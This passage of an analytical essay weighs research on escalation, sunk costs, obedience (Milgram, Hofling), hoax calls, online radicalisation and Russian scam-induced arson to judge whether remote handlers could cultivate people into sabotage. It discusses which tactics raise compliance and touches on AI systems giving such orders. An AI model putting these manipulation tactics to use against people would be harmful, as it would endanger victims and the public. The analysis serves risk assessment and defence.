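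Students who had made the choice themselves and watched it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $8 million to $9 million in the other groups. Neither failure nor responsibility alone made people put more in. Staw attributed the increase to self-justification, since people who have chosen badly want to prove that the choice was right, and putting in more money might still do so. A scam victim is in the same position because she decided to trust Giovanni, perhaps against her family's advice.

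Money already spent can have a similar pull. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that a person cannot get back, so it should not affect what they do next. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested whether it does in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). With the help of a university theatre, they randomly assigned 60 people to pay the full $15 or a discounted $13 or $8 for the same season ticket. Over the first half of the season, the full-price group went to 4.1 of the five plays on average, and the discount groups went to about 3.3. The difference was no longer reliable in the second half, so the effect seems to have worn off within months.

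In another of their experiments, people imagined running an aircraft company. A rival had begun to sell a better plane than the one the company was developing. When the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget, 41 of 48 people (85 per cent) would spend the last million to finish the plane. When the company had spent nothing, and an employee suggested putting its last million into the same inferior plane, only 10 of 60 (17 per cent) would do so.

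Later work supports the effect but suggests that it is often smaller than this. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) asked 36 groups of participants how likely they were to attend a football match in freezing weather. People who imagined having paid for the ticket said they were somewhat more likely to go than those who imagined getting it free. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled several decades of research on escalation and found that sunk costs and personal responsibility for the first decision were among the factors associated with greater escalation. *On the Sunk-Cost Effect in Economic Decision-Making*, a meta-analysis by Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015), separates decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project.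 A victim choosing whether to send another payment believes she is making the second kind of decision.

Most of these experiments are about money, but a cultivated target has also invested in a relationship. In *Is There a Sunk Cost Effect in Committed Relationships?* (Rego, Arantes and Magalhães, 2018), participants who imagined being in an unhappy relationship were more inclined to stay if they had put money and effort into it. The relationships were imaginary, and staying in a bad relationship is much less extreme than committing a crime to keep it. But the result makes it plausible that months of messages to Giovanni would make the widow reluctant to give him up.

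### When the next step could win the money back

People are most likely to keep putting more into a failing course when the next step looks able to recover what they have lost. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson showed this in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990). They asked people to imagine having just lost $30. Only about 40 per cent would then accept an even chance of winning or losing $9, which could not make up the loss. When the choice was instead between a certain $10 and a one-in-three chance of winning $30, about 60 per cent took the gamble, which could have won back the full $30.

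People can also be quite good at stopping when their losses show that the next attempt is likely to fail. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), in *De-escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, gave experienced geologists scenarios in which a company had drilled one or more dry wells. The more dry wells there were, the less willing the geologists were to fund another. Their sunk costs were rising, but each dry well was also evidence that there was no oil.

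Scammers hide that evidence. The fake platforms that Gressel and colleagues describe display growing profits, so the victim does not see a series of losses. Given what she believes, paying again may be reasonable. Suppose she believes she has $100,000 on the platform and is told that a $5,000 fee would release it. If she thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that this is true, the fee is a sensible bet. Her past payments matter because the handler still seems to be holding them, which gives her a reason to continue even if she is immune to the sunk-cost effect.

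Disabling a pump would ordinarily do nothing to recover the widow's savings, so escalation gives her no reason to do it. This is the main reason to expect sunk costs to lead to further payments much more readily than to sabotage. But if Giovanni, her handler, tells her that the money will come back once the pump stops, sabotage becomes a way for her to recover the loss. Scammers in Russia have similarly promised to return victims' stolen money in exchange for arson.

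Such an offer works much like a bribe, except that the handler does not need any money. For a victim who believes the promise, getting her savings back is worth as much as being paid the same sum, and if Thaler and Johnson are right, it may be more tempting. We cannot estimate from these experiments how many people would damage someone else's property to recover their savings. Staw's students were spending a company's money, Arkes and Blumer's theatregoers were spending their own evenings, and nobody in either study had to commit a crime.

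A handler could also make the relationship depend on the widow's compliance and treat refusal as proof that she never loved him. She would then act to save what she had invested in him, without any promise of money. This probably works less well than an offer to return her savings, because she has to believe that a man who loves her would want the town's water cut off, and the demand gives her a reason to doubt him.

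### Many steps and a bond

People who think small steps can lead to serious harm can fairly object that most of this evidence covers only the start of the process. In a typical foot-in-the-door experiment, a stranger makes one small request and one larger one a few days apart, whereas cultivation involves dozens of requests over months from someone the target may love. They can point to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the shocks rose in many small increments, and to Iranian handlers, who have set recruits tasks that become more serious step by step.

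If each step multiplied the odds of agreeing to the final request by 1.9, seven steps would raise a 1 per cent chance to nearly 50 per cent, and eight would raise it past 60 per cent. But this assumes that every step works as well as the one before, and no meta-analysis has shown that the effects multiply across steps. If a woman already thinks of herself as helpful after three favours, a fourth may do little to change how she sees herself.

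Some evidence suggests that a second step adds to the effect of the first. Goldman, Creason and McCall (1981), in *Compliance Employing a Two-Feet-in-the-Door Procedure*, found that adding a medium-sized request between the small and large ones raised agreement further. Guéguen, in *Compliance and the Four Walls Technique*, reported that people who had answered yes to several questions complied more with a later request, though the doubts about his other work apply here too. Experiments with two or three steps towards a harmless goal do not test most of the progression from emotional trust to physical sabotage.

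Experiments on cheating use longer sequences and come closer to wrongdoing. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016), people advised a partner over many rounds on how much money was in a jar. When lying earned them more money, their lies grew over time. Brain scans of some participants showed that the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, responded less to lying with repetition. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) found that people cheated more when the reward for cheating rose gradually than when they faced the large reward without a build-up. Welsh and colleagues argue that people excuse each small offence to themselves, which makes the next one easier to excuse.

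Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*. In four experiments, 983 people played a game in which they could gain an advantage by bribing an official. They were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came all at once than when they had worked up to it through minor bribes. This may be because a single serious act is easier to excuse than a series. If so, gradual requests could even make a handler less likely to succeed, because each one gives the target another chance to notice what is going on.

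These experiments had conflicting results on whether small transgressions make larger ones more or less likely, and all of them concern lies and small sums of money. The participants acted for their own gain, whereas a cultivated target acts because someone asks. So even the findings that support a slippery slope apply more to a person who drifts into embezzlement than to a technician whom a handler leads to sabotage a pump.

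There is even less evidence on the bond. The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues ended with a single harmless request from each partner. No experiment has combined months of affection with a long series of increasingly harmful requests, and no ethics committee would approve one that ended in real damage. The FBI has observed that witting money mules generally begin as unwitting ones. This is real-world evidence of a long sequence, but it leaves out the unwitting mules who stopped when they began to suspect.

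That omission matters more as the sequence gets longer. Suppose nine in ten of the remaining targets carry out each new request, which would be a very high rate for requests that keep getting worse. After eight requests, only 43 per cent would still be complying. The others would have refused at some point, and by then they would know a good deal about what the handler wanted.

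## Obedience to someone who is not in the room

In the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, a long series of small steps led many people to do something they seem to have thought was dangerous. Milgram also measured how much influence the person giving the orders lost by leaving the room, which is relevant to a remote-only handler, who is never in the room.

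Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes an experiment in which a volunteer "teacher" tested a "learner", played by an actor, on pairs of words. The experimenter told the teacher to give an electric shock for each mistake, rising from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. The shocks were fake, but the learner grunted, demanded to be let out at 150 volts, screamed at 285, and later stopped answering. When the teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on and, if necessary, assured him that the shocks were painful but not dangerous.

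In the version Milgram used as the baseline for his later comparisons, 26 of 40 men (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts. When the experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left and gave the rest by telephone, only 9 of 40 did (22.5 per cent). JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* rounds this to 23 per cent, while Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions* gives 20.5 per cent, which is impossible with 40 people. The sample size matters more than these differences, because with 40 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 38 per cent.

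Some participants who took orders by telephone secretly gave weaker shocks than the experimenter had ordered, and a few assured him that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Such hidden disobedience is a particular problem for a handler who wants sabotage. A scammer knows whether the money has arrived, but Giovanni would have to take the widow's word that she had disabled the pump unless he could get a photograph or see the effects.

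When a participant refused to continue, the experimenter could often change their mind by coming back into the laboratory. A remote-only handler cannot do this. The telephone participants had also met the experimenter, come to his university and taken his money, so they were easier to influence than people who had only ever heard a voice. In other ways they were harder to influence than a cultivated target, because Milgram's experimenter made no threats, offered no reward for continuing and meant nothing to them personally. Nine in forty is therefore a poor estimate of what Giovanni could achieve, but the drop from 26 shows that the same orders can be much less effective when the person giving them leaves the room.

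### What else changed obedience

In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets. The conditions below are the most relevant to a handler.

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter present, learner in another room and mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
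| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage, with no orders to raise it | 1 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room as the teacher | 16 of 40 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher only reads out the words and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

Recorded instructions produced somewhat more obedience than the telephone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all four conditions in which the experimenter left, 33 per cent of participants obeyed fully, compared with 46 per cent in the rest. The conditions also differed in many other ways. After adjusting for these, Haslam and colleagues found that distance reduced the odds of full obedience by a factor of about three (their regression coefficient was −1.14, and e^1.14 is 3.1). Comparing 26 with 9 directly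 gives a factor of about six.

Both factors are larger than 1.9, the amount by which a small first request multiplies the odds of agreement, as estimated from Dillard and colleagues' meta-analysis. Comparing such different experiments is risky, but it suggests that a handler may lose more by being absent than they gain by starting with a small request.

The rest of the table is mixed for a handler. The people who drink a town's water are out of the technician's sight, like the learner behind the wall, which should make it easier to harm them. But some may be the technician's friends and family, and very few of Milgram's participants would go on shocking someone they knew. The last result is the most worrying. If a handler could divide an act of sabotage so that most of the people involved had only minor tasks, those people might be far more willing to take part than the one who had to disable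 the pump.

### Belief in the shocks, and in the science

Many participants seem to have doubted that the set-up was real. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Milgram's notes suggest some conditions were hard to take seriously. Someone who suspects that the learner is acting has not shown a willingness to hurt anyone. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond the four standard phrases he was supposed to use when people hesitated. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, draws on historical research suggesting that Milgram kept adjusting the procedure to get high rates of compliance.

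These criticisms weaken the 65 per cent figure as a statement about human nature more than they weaken the comparison between conditions, because the experimenter's script and the learner's protests were much the same in both. But Milgram ran the conditions at different times and did not assign people to the laboratory or the telephone at random. If the telephone version was more or less believable than the original, that could explain part of the difference in obedience.

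Other critics accept that many participants believed in the shocks but deny that they were simply following orders. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* argues that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and thought the science worthwhile. Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith tested this by asking psychologists and students to rate how much a participant in each of 15 conditions would identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience tended to be higher where the raters expected participants to identify with the experimenter.

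An online experiment fits this account. PsyPost's *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* reports that researchers asked 198 postgraduates to attach negative descriptions to a range of social groups. Those who thought the task would advance neuroscience completed more of it than those who thought it was for social science. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a later analysis of this kind of experiment found that people became less likely to comply as the experimenter's prompts grew more forceful.

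If identification matters more than orders, distance may be less of a handicap, since people can identify with someone they have never met. Months of messages might build that identification better than an hour in a laboratory. But the widow and Giovanni share a hope of living together, which gives her no reason to cut off the town's water. He would also have to give her a cause, and if she sabotaged a pump for it, she would be acting on conviction as much as on trust.

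### Newer experiments that stop at 150 volts

Ethics committees no longer allow the full procedure, so researchers now stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to leave. Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb used this shorter version to test how the experimenter's distance affects obedience, with 160 randomly assigned participants. When the experimenter was in the room, 69 of 80 participants (86 per cent) followed every instruction, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). When he was in a different room, 59 of 80 did (74 per cent).

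That is a much smaller drop than Milgram's, and it is borderline significant on a simple test (p is about 0.05). The difference may have been smaller because the experimenter was only next door, or because the session ended just as the learner's protests became serious, whereas Milgram's participants had another 20 switches on which to change their minds. The later part of the scale is the relevant part for a handler, because almost anyone will agree to the early requests.

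The learner's position mattered at least as much. Full obedience fell from 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere to 57 of 80 when he sat in the same room. (The two pairs of counts total 128 and 127, so one of them must be slightly wrong.) Dolinski and Grzyb explain both results as a conflict for the participant, who does not want to let down either person. Continuing hurts the learner, but stopping lets down the experimenter, who has paid for the session and hopes for good data.

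This explanation is a reason to doubt that distance makes cultivation harmless. Milgram also noticed that people were reluctant to hurt the experimenter's feelings, even though they had known him for less than an hour. The widow has known Giovanni for months and believes she loves him. Affection could make up for some of the influence a handler loses by being absent, though nobody has measured how much.

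A bond with the victim probably reduces obedience. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), 36 of 40 people went to 150 volts in the usual set-up. Grzyb and Dolinski expected fewer to do so if participants had first taught the learner the material, and the results partly confirmed this.

### When a machine gives the orders

The clearest experiments on obedience to machines have used robots, and their results conflict. In 2013 James Young's group at the University of Manitoba had either a person or a small humanoid robot tell participants to keep doing the tedious job of renaming computer files for up to 80 minutes. About 86 per cent stayed to the end for the person and 46 per cent for the robot, although only 27 people took part. Ten years later Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dolinski put a robot in charge of the 150-volt procedure,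 and 90 per cent of participants pressed every switch, the same as for a human experimenter.

Boredom may explain the difference. Nobody could see much point in renaming files, so their only reason to continue was the authority of whoever was asking, whereas the shocks seemed to belong to a real experiment run by a real university. If so, people were obeying the institution behind the robot, and an AI without one should expect less obedience.

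Both robots also stood in the room with the participant. An AI that sends messages is more like Milgram's experimenter on the telephone than like those robots. *A Phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) comes closer to testing the influence of software alone. It studied the moral decisions of 165 people randomly assigned to a control group or to groups influenced by an AI, an AI with reasoning, or humans. But conforming to someone else's view of a moral question is much easier than carrying out an order to hurt someone. The cases of chatbot users who acted on a model's instructions are more realistic, but they have no comparison group.

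### Nurses and fast-food managers on the telephone

Orders by telephone can be very effective at work. In a hospital study published in 1966 by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger who said he was a doctor rang nurses on the ward and told them to give a patient an overdose of an unapproved drug, which was actually a placebo. At least 95 per cent of the nurses went along with the order, according to JoVE, although it broke hospital rules. The researchers asked other nurses what they would do in that situation, and those nurses did not expect many to comply.

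But the nurses were not knowingly harming anyone. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that about half of those who complied had noticed that the dose was too high and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The others had not noticed. In sabotage terms, this was disguised harm, and a job title and an urgent request were enough to disguise it.

This obedience was also fragile. Rank and Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 with an overdose order in the name of a doctor whom the nurses knew. Only two of 18 nurses were prepared to follow it, even though the doctor's name was more familiar than in the first study, which might have made them more obedient. A nurse who can ask a colleague whether the dose looks right is much harder to fool, and JoVE notes that the chance to talk to colleagues reduced compliance.

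Criminals and pranksters have used the same method as this experiment, but more cruelly. For at least ten years from 1994, a man who claimed to be a police officer phoned restaurants and grocery stores, mostly in small American towns, and got managers to strip-search employees and humiliate them in other ways. People reported more than 70 such calls in 30 states. In 2004, at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, an assistant manager detained a young employee on the caller's orders, and the manager's fiancé then sexually abused the employee.

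Police arrested a man for that call, but a jury acquitted him. Prosecutors never charged him over the other calls, though police reported that they stopped after his arrest. The fiancé received a five-year prison sentence and the assistant manager received probation for what they did on the caller's instructions. A civil jury awarded the employee about $6 million from McDonald's.

These people could see the harm they were doing to someone in front of them, yet they obeyed a stranger on the phone. That counts against the idea that visible harm always stops people. But they thought they were helping the police, and the caller was more involved than Milgram's absent experimenter. He supervised them by staying on the line for hours, asking what was happening and telling them what to do next.

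Two other workers at the restaurant refused to take part. One of them, a maintenance man, objected so strongly that the assistant manager checked the caller's story, and the hoax collapsed. Refusals had a similar effect in Milgram's laboratory, where 36 of the 40 participants stopped when two other teachers refused to go on. Other managers who hung up on the caller had little to report, so nobody knows how many did, and we can't calculate a success rate from the 70 calls.

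Callers have used the same kind of claim to get people to damage property. Besides the restaurant workers who smashed their windows to prevent an explosion, staff at several American hotels broke windows or set off sprinklers in 2009 for callers who claimed to be dealing with an emergency. Scammers posing as security officers have also got people in Russia to set fires. Almost none of the American staff had any relationship with the caller, so these cases are evidence of the power of authority and urgency but provide little evidence about cultivation.

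### Extremists who radicalised online

Research on violent extremism allows a rough comparison between remote and in-person influence when the final act is unmistakably harmful. In *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation*, Hamid and Ariza (2022) compiled a database of 439 people involved in 245 completed or thwarted jihadist attacks in eight Western countries between 2014 and the start of 2021. Of the 238 people who had radicalised mostly in person, 68 (29 per cent) completed an attack, compared with nine of the 77 (12 per cent) who had radicalised mostly online.

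Hamid and Ariza also give completion rates of 40 and 13 per cent, but they divided the number of people who completed attacks by the number whom the authorities thwarted. When everyone in each category is counted, people who radicalised in person were about 2.4 times as likely to complete an attack, rather than the three times given in their summary. The gap remains among lone attackers (60 per cent against 18) and among people in groups (19 against 5).

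The database cannot show whether online influence is too weak to make people go through with violence, because it contains only people who attacked or whom the authorities stopped. It leaves out those who lost their nerve and quietly gave up, so most of the evidence on whether online or in-person recruits back out more often is missing.

The police may account for much of the gap instead. Several people in the online group searched social media for help with their plots and found an informant or an undercover officer. Hamid and Ariza also had to judge from patchy evidence where each person had radicalised, and many thwarted plots never become public. Eight people who had apparently radicalised through propaganda alone, with no contact with anyone, all completed their attacks. This exception may reflect how cases were classified, because the researchers used that category only when the authorities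 had publicly described someone in those terms, which may be more likely after an attack than after an arrest.

Research on 437 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales similarly found that plots devised online were the least likely to get past the planning stage and the most likely to be foiled, according to Breese (2022) in *Study shows radicalisation is now more likely to take place online*. The researchers used risk assessments by psychologists and probation officers, who in most cases had the chance to interview the offender, according to GNET. This gave them better evidence on each person, but they too saw only people who had been caught and convicted. Whittaker (2021), in *Online Radicalisation*, objects to dividing people into online and offline groups, since terrorists use the internet heavily while local networks and face-to-face contact still seem to be key.

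In Policing Insight, the same researchers suggest a more practical reason for the difference. People who radicalised online appeared to have less access to the knowledge, networks and materials they would need for further crimes. A would-be bomber without friends in the movement has to learn everything alone, but this disadvantage would hardly affect a technician at a water plant, who already knows how the pump works and has a key to the building. The remaining question would be whether she was willing, which the extremism figures do not measure.

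### What a voice can still do

Distance makes it harder for a handler to watch the target and easier for the target to leave. When Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone, participants could cheat, or refuse without the embarrassment of doing it to his face. Giovanni can't easily watch the widow either, but leaving is harder for her because she would risk losing a man she loves, while Milgram's participants had no such tie to the experimenter. She could still put off the task, or say that she had tried and failed, without losing him.

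A claim of authority loses much less force over the telephone. A caller who sounds like a doctor or a police officer can supply both the order and a reason it is acceptable, and urgency discourages the listener from checking either. This works best when the listener is alone with the caller and the act seems to fall within someone's official duties. Water plant managers should worry about this because a stranger posing as a safety official might get a pump shut down in ten minutes, without months of affection.

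Giovanni would struggle to do this himself because a lover has no authority over a water plant. He could bring in a second character who does, as the scammers did when they introduced former law-enforcement officials to the retired teacher in Tennessee. The widow's trust in Giovanni might make her less likely to question the official. But she works with people who know how the plant is run, and a call to a supervisor could expose the story.

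## Phone-scam victims who set fires in Russia

Since 2022, phone scammers posing as bank staff, police and security officers have persuaded people in Russia to set fire to military enlistment offices, banks and police cars. The scammers never met these people and had usually taken their savings first. The fires are the strongest evidence that remote cultivation can get people to do more than hand over money.

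The fullest count comes from *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025), an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona. It attributes 187 attacks to scammers: six in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Arson by opponents of the war fell from 71 attacks in 2022 to 21 in 2023 and one in 2024. Scammers also organised at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the presidential election of March 2024, in which people poured dye into ballot boxes, burned voting booths and set off fireworks. These must be additional to the 92, because 65 of the 92 took place between 13 and 27 December, leaving only 27 for the rest of the year. Mediazona's figures stop at the end of 2024, but the attacks continued, and some of the most damaging date from 2025 and 2026.

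### From the first call to a ten-year sentence

In the summer of 2023, callers claiming to be security officials told Zhumagul Kurbanova, a 66-year-old pensioner, that her savings were at risk. She borrowed 200,000 roubles (about $2,000) and transferred them to what they said was a safe account, and the money disappeared.

The callers then offered her a way to punish the thieves. They said that if she set fire to an enlistment office in St Petersburg, the scammers would come out and the authorities could catch them. They told her it was her duty as a citizen, promised her a state reward of 50,000 roubles, and threatened her with a debt of one million if she refused.

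On 1 August she went to the building. At the door she became nervous, dropped the bottle and set fire to what had spilled. She then recorded a report for the callers and went home to wait for their thanks. Officers knocked at two in the morning. She later said she opened the door calmly because she did not realise they had come about a crime.

Prosecutors charged Kurbanova with a terrorist act and asked for 12 years, and the court sentenced her to 10. She told the court that she had wanted the scammers in jail so that other people would not suffer, and described in detail how they had deceived her.

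The day before Kurbanova's fire, a 77-year-old woman in Kaluga, Olga Morozova, set fire to the window of another enlistment office. Scammers had first called her about eight weeks earlier, and she had since lost 800,000 roubles of her own and her husband's savings. Police arrested her immediately. She received a one-year suspended sentence because prosecutors charged her with attempted arson instead of terrorism. Mediazona could not work out how investigators choose between the two charges.

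### What the callers relied on

Mediazona analysed 45 published verdicts, 24 of which recount the defendant's testimony in detail. The callers began by posing as officials, and they sent forged documents to support the claim. Eduard Ovcharenko, a 52-year-old sailor, had doubts about his task until he received a picture of an order that seemed to come from the Investigative Committee, Russia's main criminal investigation agency.

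Most of the victims had also lost money or taken out loans, and the callers promised that they would get the money back. Escalation of commitment, in which people go further to recover what they have already lost, could therefore lead to property damage. But victims could be recruited without losing money first. Tuaita Shamsudinova, a divorced mother in Tver, had transferred nothing because the bank rejected her loan application. She agreed to start a small fire at an enlistment office to clear loans that did not exist. When she realised what had happened and reproached the caller, he told her that he was a scammer and that the police were already looking for her.

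The callers usually said that criminals were hiding in the building and that a fire would help the security services catch them. None of the convicted scam arsonists had a clear anti-war position, and their character references often described them as patriots or supporters of the president. The callers did not need to change these people's loyalties, because the false story made starting a fire seem like a loyal citizen's duty. Disguising the sabotage this way worked partly because the targets were law-abiding.

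The callers also relied heavily on fear. They told a man from Berdsk that eight million roubles had passed through his accounts to the Ukrainian army and that he was facing a treason case. Kolomychenko (2026) argues in *Russia's Cyberfraud Epidemic Is Now a Political Issue* that Russia's wartime crackdown on dissent has made it much easier to scare people like this. If she is right, the same calls might work less well in a country where people have less reason to fear a treason charge.

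The callers also regained much of the influence that Milgram's experimenter lost by leaving the room. They told victims to tell no one, sometimes under threat of prosecution, and stayed in near-constant contact with them. An 82-year-old in Perm spoke to the callers at least 155 times in nine days. Before an attack, they often asked the victim to keep a phone camera running, which let them check that the attack happened and made it harder for the victim to back out unnoticed.

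Some targets who had accepted the callers' story ignored warnings from people they knew. Elena Degtereva, a cleaner in Komsomolsk-on-Amur, pushed past her son when he blocked her way and told her that the callers were fraudsters. Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, told her boss that she was working with the FSB, Russia's security service. He said that scammers had deceived her, but she did not believe him. We cannot tell from these two cases how often such warnings fail, because people whose families stopped them would not appear in the verdicts.

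### Romance as a way in

None of this required affection, and most of the victims were not in love with anyone on the phone. Some later cases start with a romance that ends early. RTVI's *Двоих молодых людей задержали в Москве из-за поджога полицейских машин* describes a 19-year-old who met what he took to be a girl on a dating site and opened a link she sent him. Callers posing as officers then told him that Ukrainian intelligence had his personal data. Under pressure, he signed an agreement to carry out seven tasks. Most involved collecting money from pensioners and converting it into cryptocurrency, and the last was to burn a police car.

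The same report describes a 13-year-old in St Petersburg who was chatting to a girl online when a man claiming to be from the FSB joined the conversation. The man said she was Ukrainian and that the boy and his parents could be prosecuted for the contact. He wanted money, and when the boy had none, the man told him to set fire to police cars instead.

The FSB has described a variant in which the target first does something that seems harmless. According to Lenta.ru's *Обнародовано огненное видео с российскими подростками* (2026), teenagers sent girls they had met online the coordinates of schools and shopping centres. Handlers then threatened them with prosecution for helping the Ukrainian army and made them start fires. Laboratory studies of small first requests leave out this kind of leverage.

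Ukrainian police say that Russian intelligence services do much the same to young Ukrainians. *РФ вербует поджигателей в соцсетях*, a report on the news site Censor.net, quotes a senior officer in Zaporizhzhia as saying that people recruited this way had started five fires in nine days. Someone posing as a girlfriend arranges to meet a young man. People posing as officers then call to tell him that she has turned out to be a saboteur, and ask him to set fire to a building to force her controller outside. Police have detained mostly men in their mid-twenties, and one detainee was a soldier.

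The handlers in these cases use the girlfriend as a pretext. She does not ask for the fire, and the young man does not start it to please her. The men's ages also suggest that confused old people are not the only ones in Russia who fall for such calls. Of the first 16 cases, which Meduza's *Arson by proxy* summarises, 11 involved people over 55, but courts and police have linked several people in their twenties and thirties to more recent fires.

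### Those who refused

Most victims never set a fire. According to Mediazona, the conversation usually ends once the money has gone. Some people break off before that if they have time to think, so the callers had good reason to stay on the phone. Interfax (2025) reported that large Russian banks suspend around 300,000 suspicious transfers a month for two days, and that the head of the central bank, Elvira Nabiullina, said about 60 per cent of the customers realise during that time that they may be victims of fraud.

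Refusing did not always end the pressure. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, did not believe the story about his local enlistment office and refused. The supposed FSB officer then threatened his family, and Vaitzel committed the arson. Olga Gulyaeva, from a village in Altai, cried and tried to refuse when a "police lieutenant" told her to attack a ballot box. He said she would be an accomplice of the criminals if she didn't, and she gave in. A 67-year-old woman in Nizhny Tagil told police that a man had been phoning her for a month to get her to burn an enlistment office.

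We know about these people because they eventually complied. Those who never gave in seldom appear in court records or the news. One refusal became public because an 18-year-old physics and technology student in Moscow took his own life shortly before New Year 2025. His mother said that he had been constantly answering calls and messages from strangers that day, and that he had refused their instructions to commit a terrorist act. Her account does not establish why he died, but if it is accurate, he resisted pressure that continued until the day he died.

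### One attack for every 13,000 fraudulent transfers

Comparing the number of attacks with the number of successful frauds gives a very rough conversion rate. Fraudsters carried out 1.17 million successful transactions in 2023, according to Bank of Russia's *Banks prevent fraudulent thefts worth ₽5.8 trillion in 2023* (2024). The 2024 total was probably about 1.2 million, because Bank of Russia's *Authorised frauds* (2025) reports 296,600 for the first quarter of 2025 and describes this as close to the average of the previous four quarters. The third quarter of 2024 was higher, at 348,590, so the year's total may have been somewhat larger.

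There were 92 attacks and 1.2 million fraudulent transfers, or about one attack for every 13,000 transfers (0.008 per cent). The rate in 2023 was almost the same.

The number of transfers is a poor substitute for the number of victims. One person may make several transfers, and some thefts involve malware or stolen card details and no conversation. Both push the true rate per deceived person above the estimate, while under-reporting pushes it down. Nabiullina said that one major bank had systematically failed to register frauds on the grounds that the customers had sent the money themselves, according to Interfax (2025). Those customers are the victims this estimate needs to count. The state-owned bank Sberbank put telephone fraud in 2024 at 295 billion roubles or more, as Kolomychenko reports, while the central bank's total for all unauthorised transactions was 27.5 billion. If the official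 number of transfers is too low by the same factor, the rate falls to about one in 140,000.

A larger problem is that scammers never asked most of their victims to burn anything. Mediazona could not establish how or why scammers pick the people they ask. The timing of the attacks suggests that requests came in waves. The table compares attacks with transfers in the three busiest periods, assuming each year's transfers were spread evenly over the year.

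| Period | Attacks | Estimated fraudulent transfers | Transfers per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2023 | 89 | 1.17 million | about 13,000 |
| 29 July to 3 August 2023 | 37 | 19,000 | about 520 |
| All of 2024, without polling stations | 92 | 1.2 million | about 13,000 |
| Three days of voting, March 2024 | 47 | 9,800 | about 210 |
| 13 to 27 December 2024 | 65 | 49,000 | about 760 |

The figures for short periods are especially rough, since some arsonists, like Morozova, had lost their money weeks before. Still, it is much more likely that callers asked more victims to set fires during those two weeks in December than that Russian fraud victims briefly became 17 times as willing to do it. The annual rate therefore mostly reflects how often scammers wanted a fire, and is little guide to how many people would have agreed to start one.

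The share of all victims who set fires understates how willing they were, but only the call centres know how many victims were asked. If scammers asked one victim in a hundred, about one in 130 of those agreed. If they asked one in a thousand, about one in 13 did. A handler who approached five people with access to a switch, each deciding independently, would have about a 4 per cent chance of at least one success at the first rate and about 33 per cent at the second. But callers presumably asked the victims who had been most obedient so far. Five particular employees at a water plant would not have been selected that way, so a handler would probably do worse with them.

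### Who wanted the fires

The FSB says that the scammers behind the waves of attacks operate from Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions*, and in later cases it has blamed Ukrainian intelligence directly. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Kyiv had not responded to the accusations about the December 2024 wave, and Mediazona notes that the Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls.

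Fraudulent call centres operated in Ukraine before the invasion, and some have since used patriotic language in their job adverts. The Global Initiative against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, found that the stolen money goes offshore or into cryptocurrency and does not help the Ukrainian economy, but a Sberbank executive claimed that about 40 per cent of it goes to the Ukrainian army. Mediazona concludes that the call centres are mainly a business, and that nobody knows whose idea it was for them to join the war.

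Russian official claims are not enough to establish who was on the other end of the phone, because the security services have staged approaches themselves. The Insider's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors on terrorism and sabotage charges* reports that an FSB branch admitted to a "social experiment" to find residents who would commit sabotage for money. That case is more relevant to the teenagers whom handlers pay to burn railway equipment than to pensioners who have lost their savings.

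### Damage and arrests

Meduza reports that most of the first 16 attacks caused no damage and that the perpetrators often chose guarded buildings with security cameras and made no attempt to escape. Attackers were still making mistakes in July 2026, when a young woman in the Kuzbass region of Siberia burned down an ice-cream kiosk she thought was a police post, according to Fontanka's *В Кузбассе девушка сожгла ларек с мороженым, думая, что это пост полиции* (2026).

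Other attacks caused costly damage. A man in Krasnoyarsk who believed he was helping to catch a corrupt official twice set fire to police vehicles in November 2025. He caused more than 1.5 million roubles (roughly $19,000) of damage, and a court sentenced him to 14 years, according to Vesti.ru's *Житель Красноярска на 14 лет отправится за решетку за поджог автомобилей полиции*. In January 2026, a woman in Nizhny Tagil set fire to two buildings, causing nearly 1.2 million roubles of damage.

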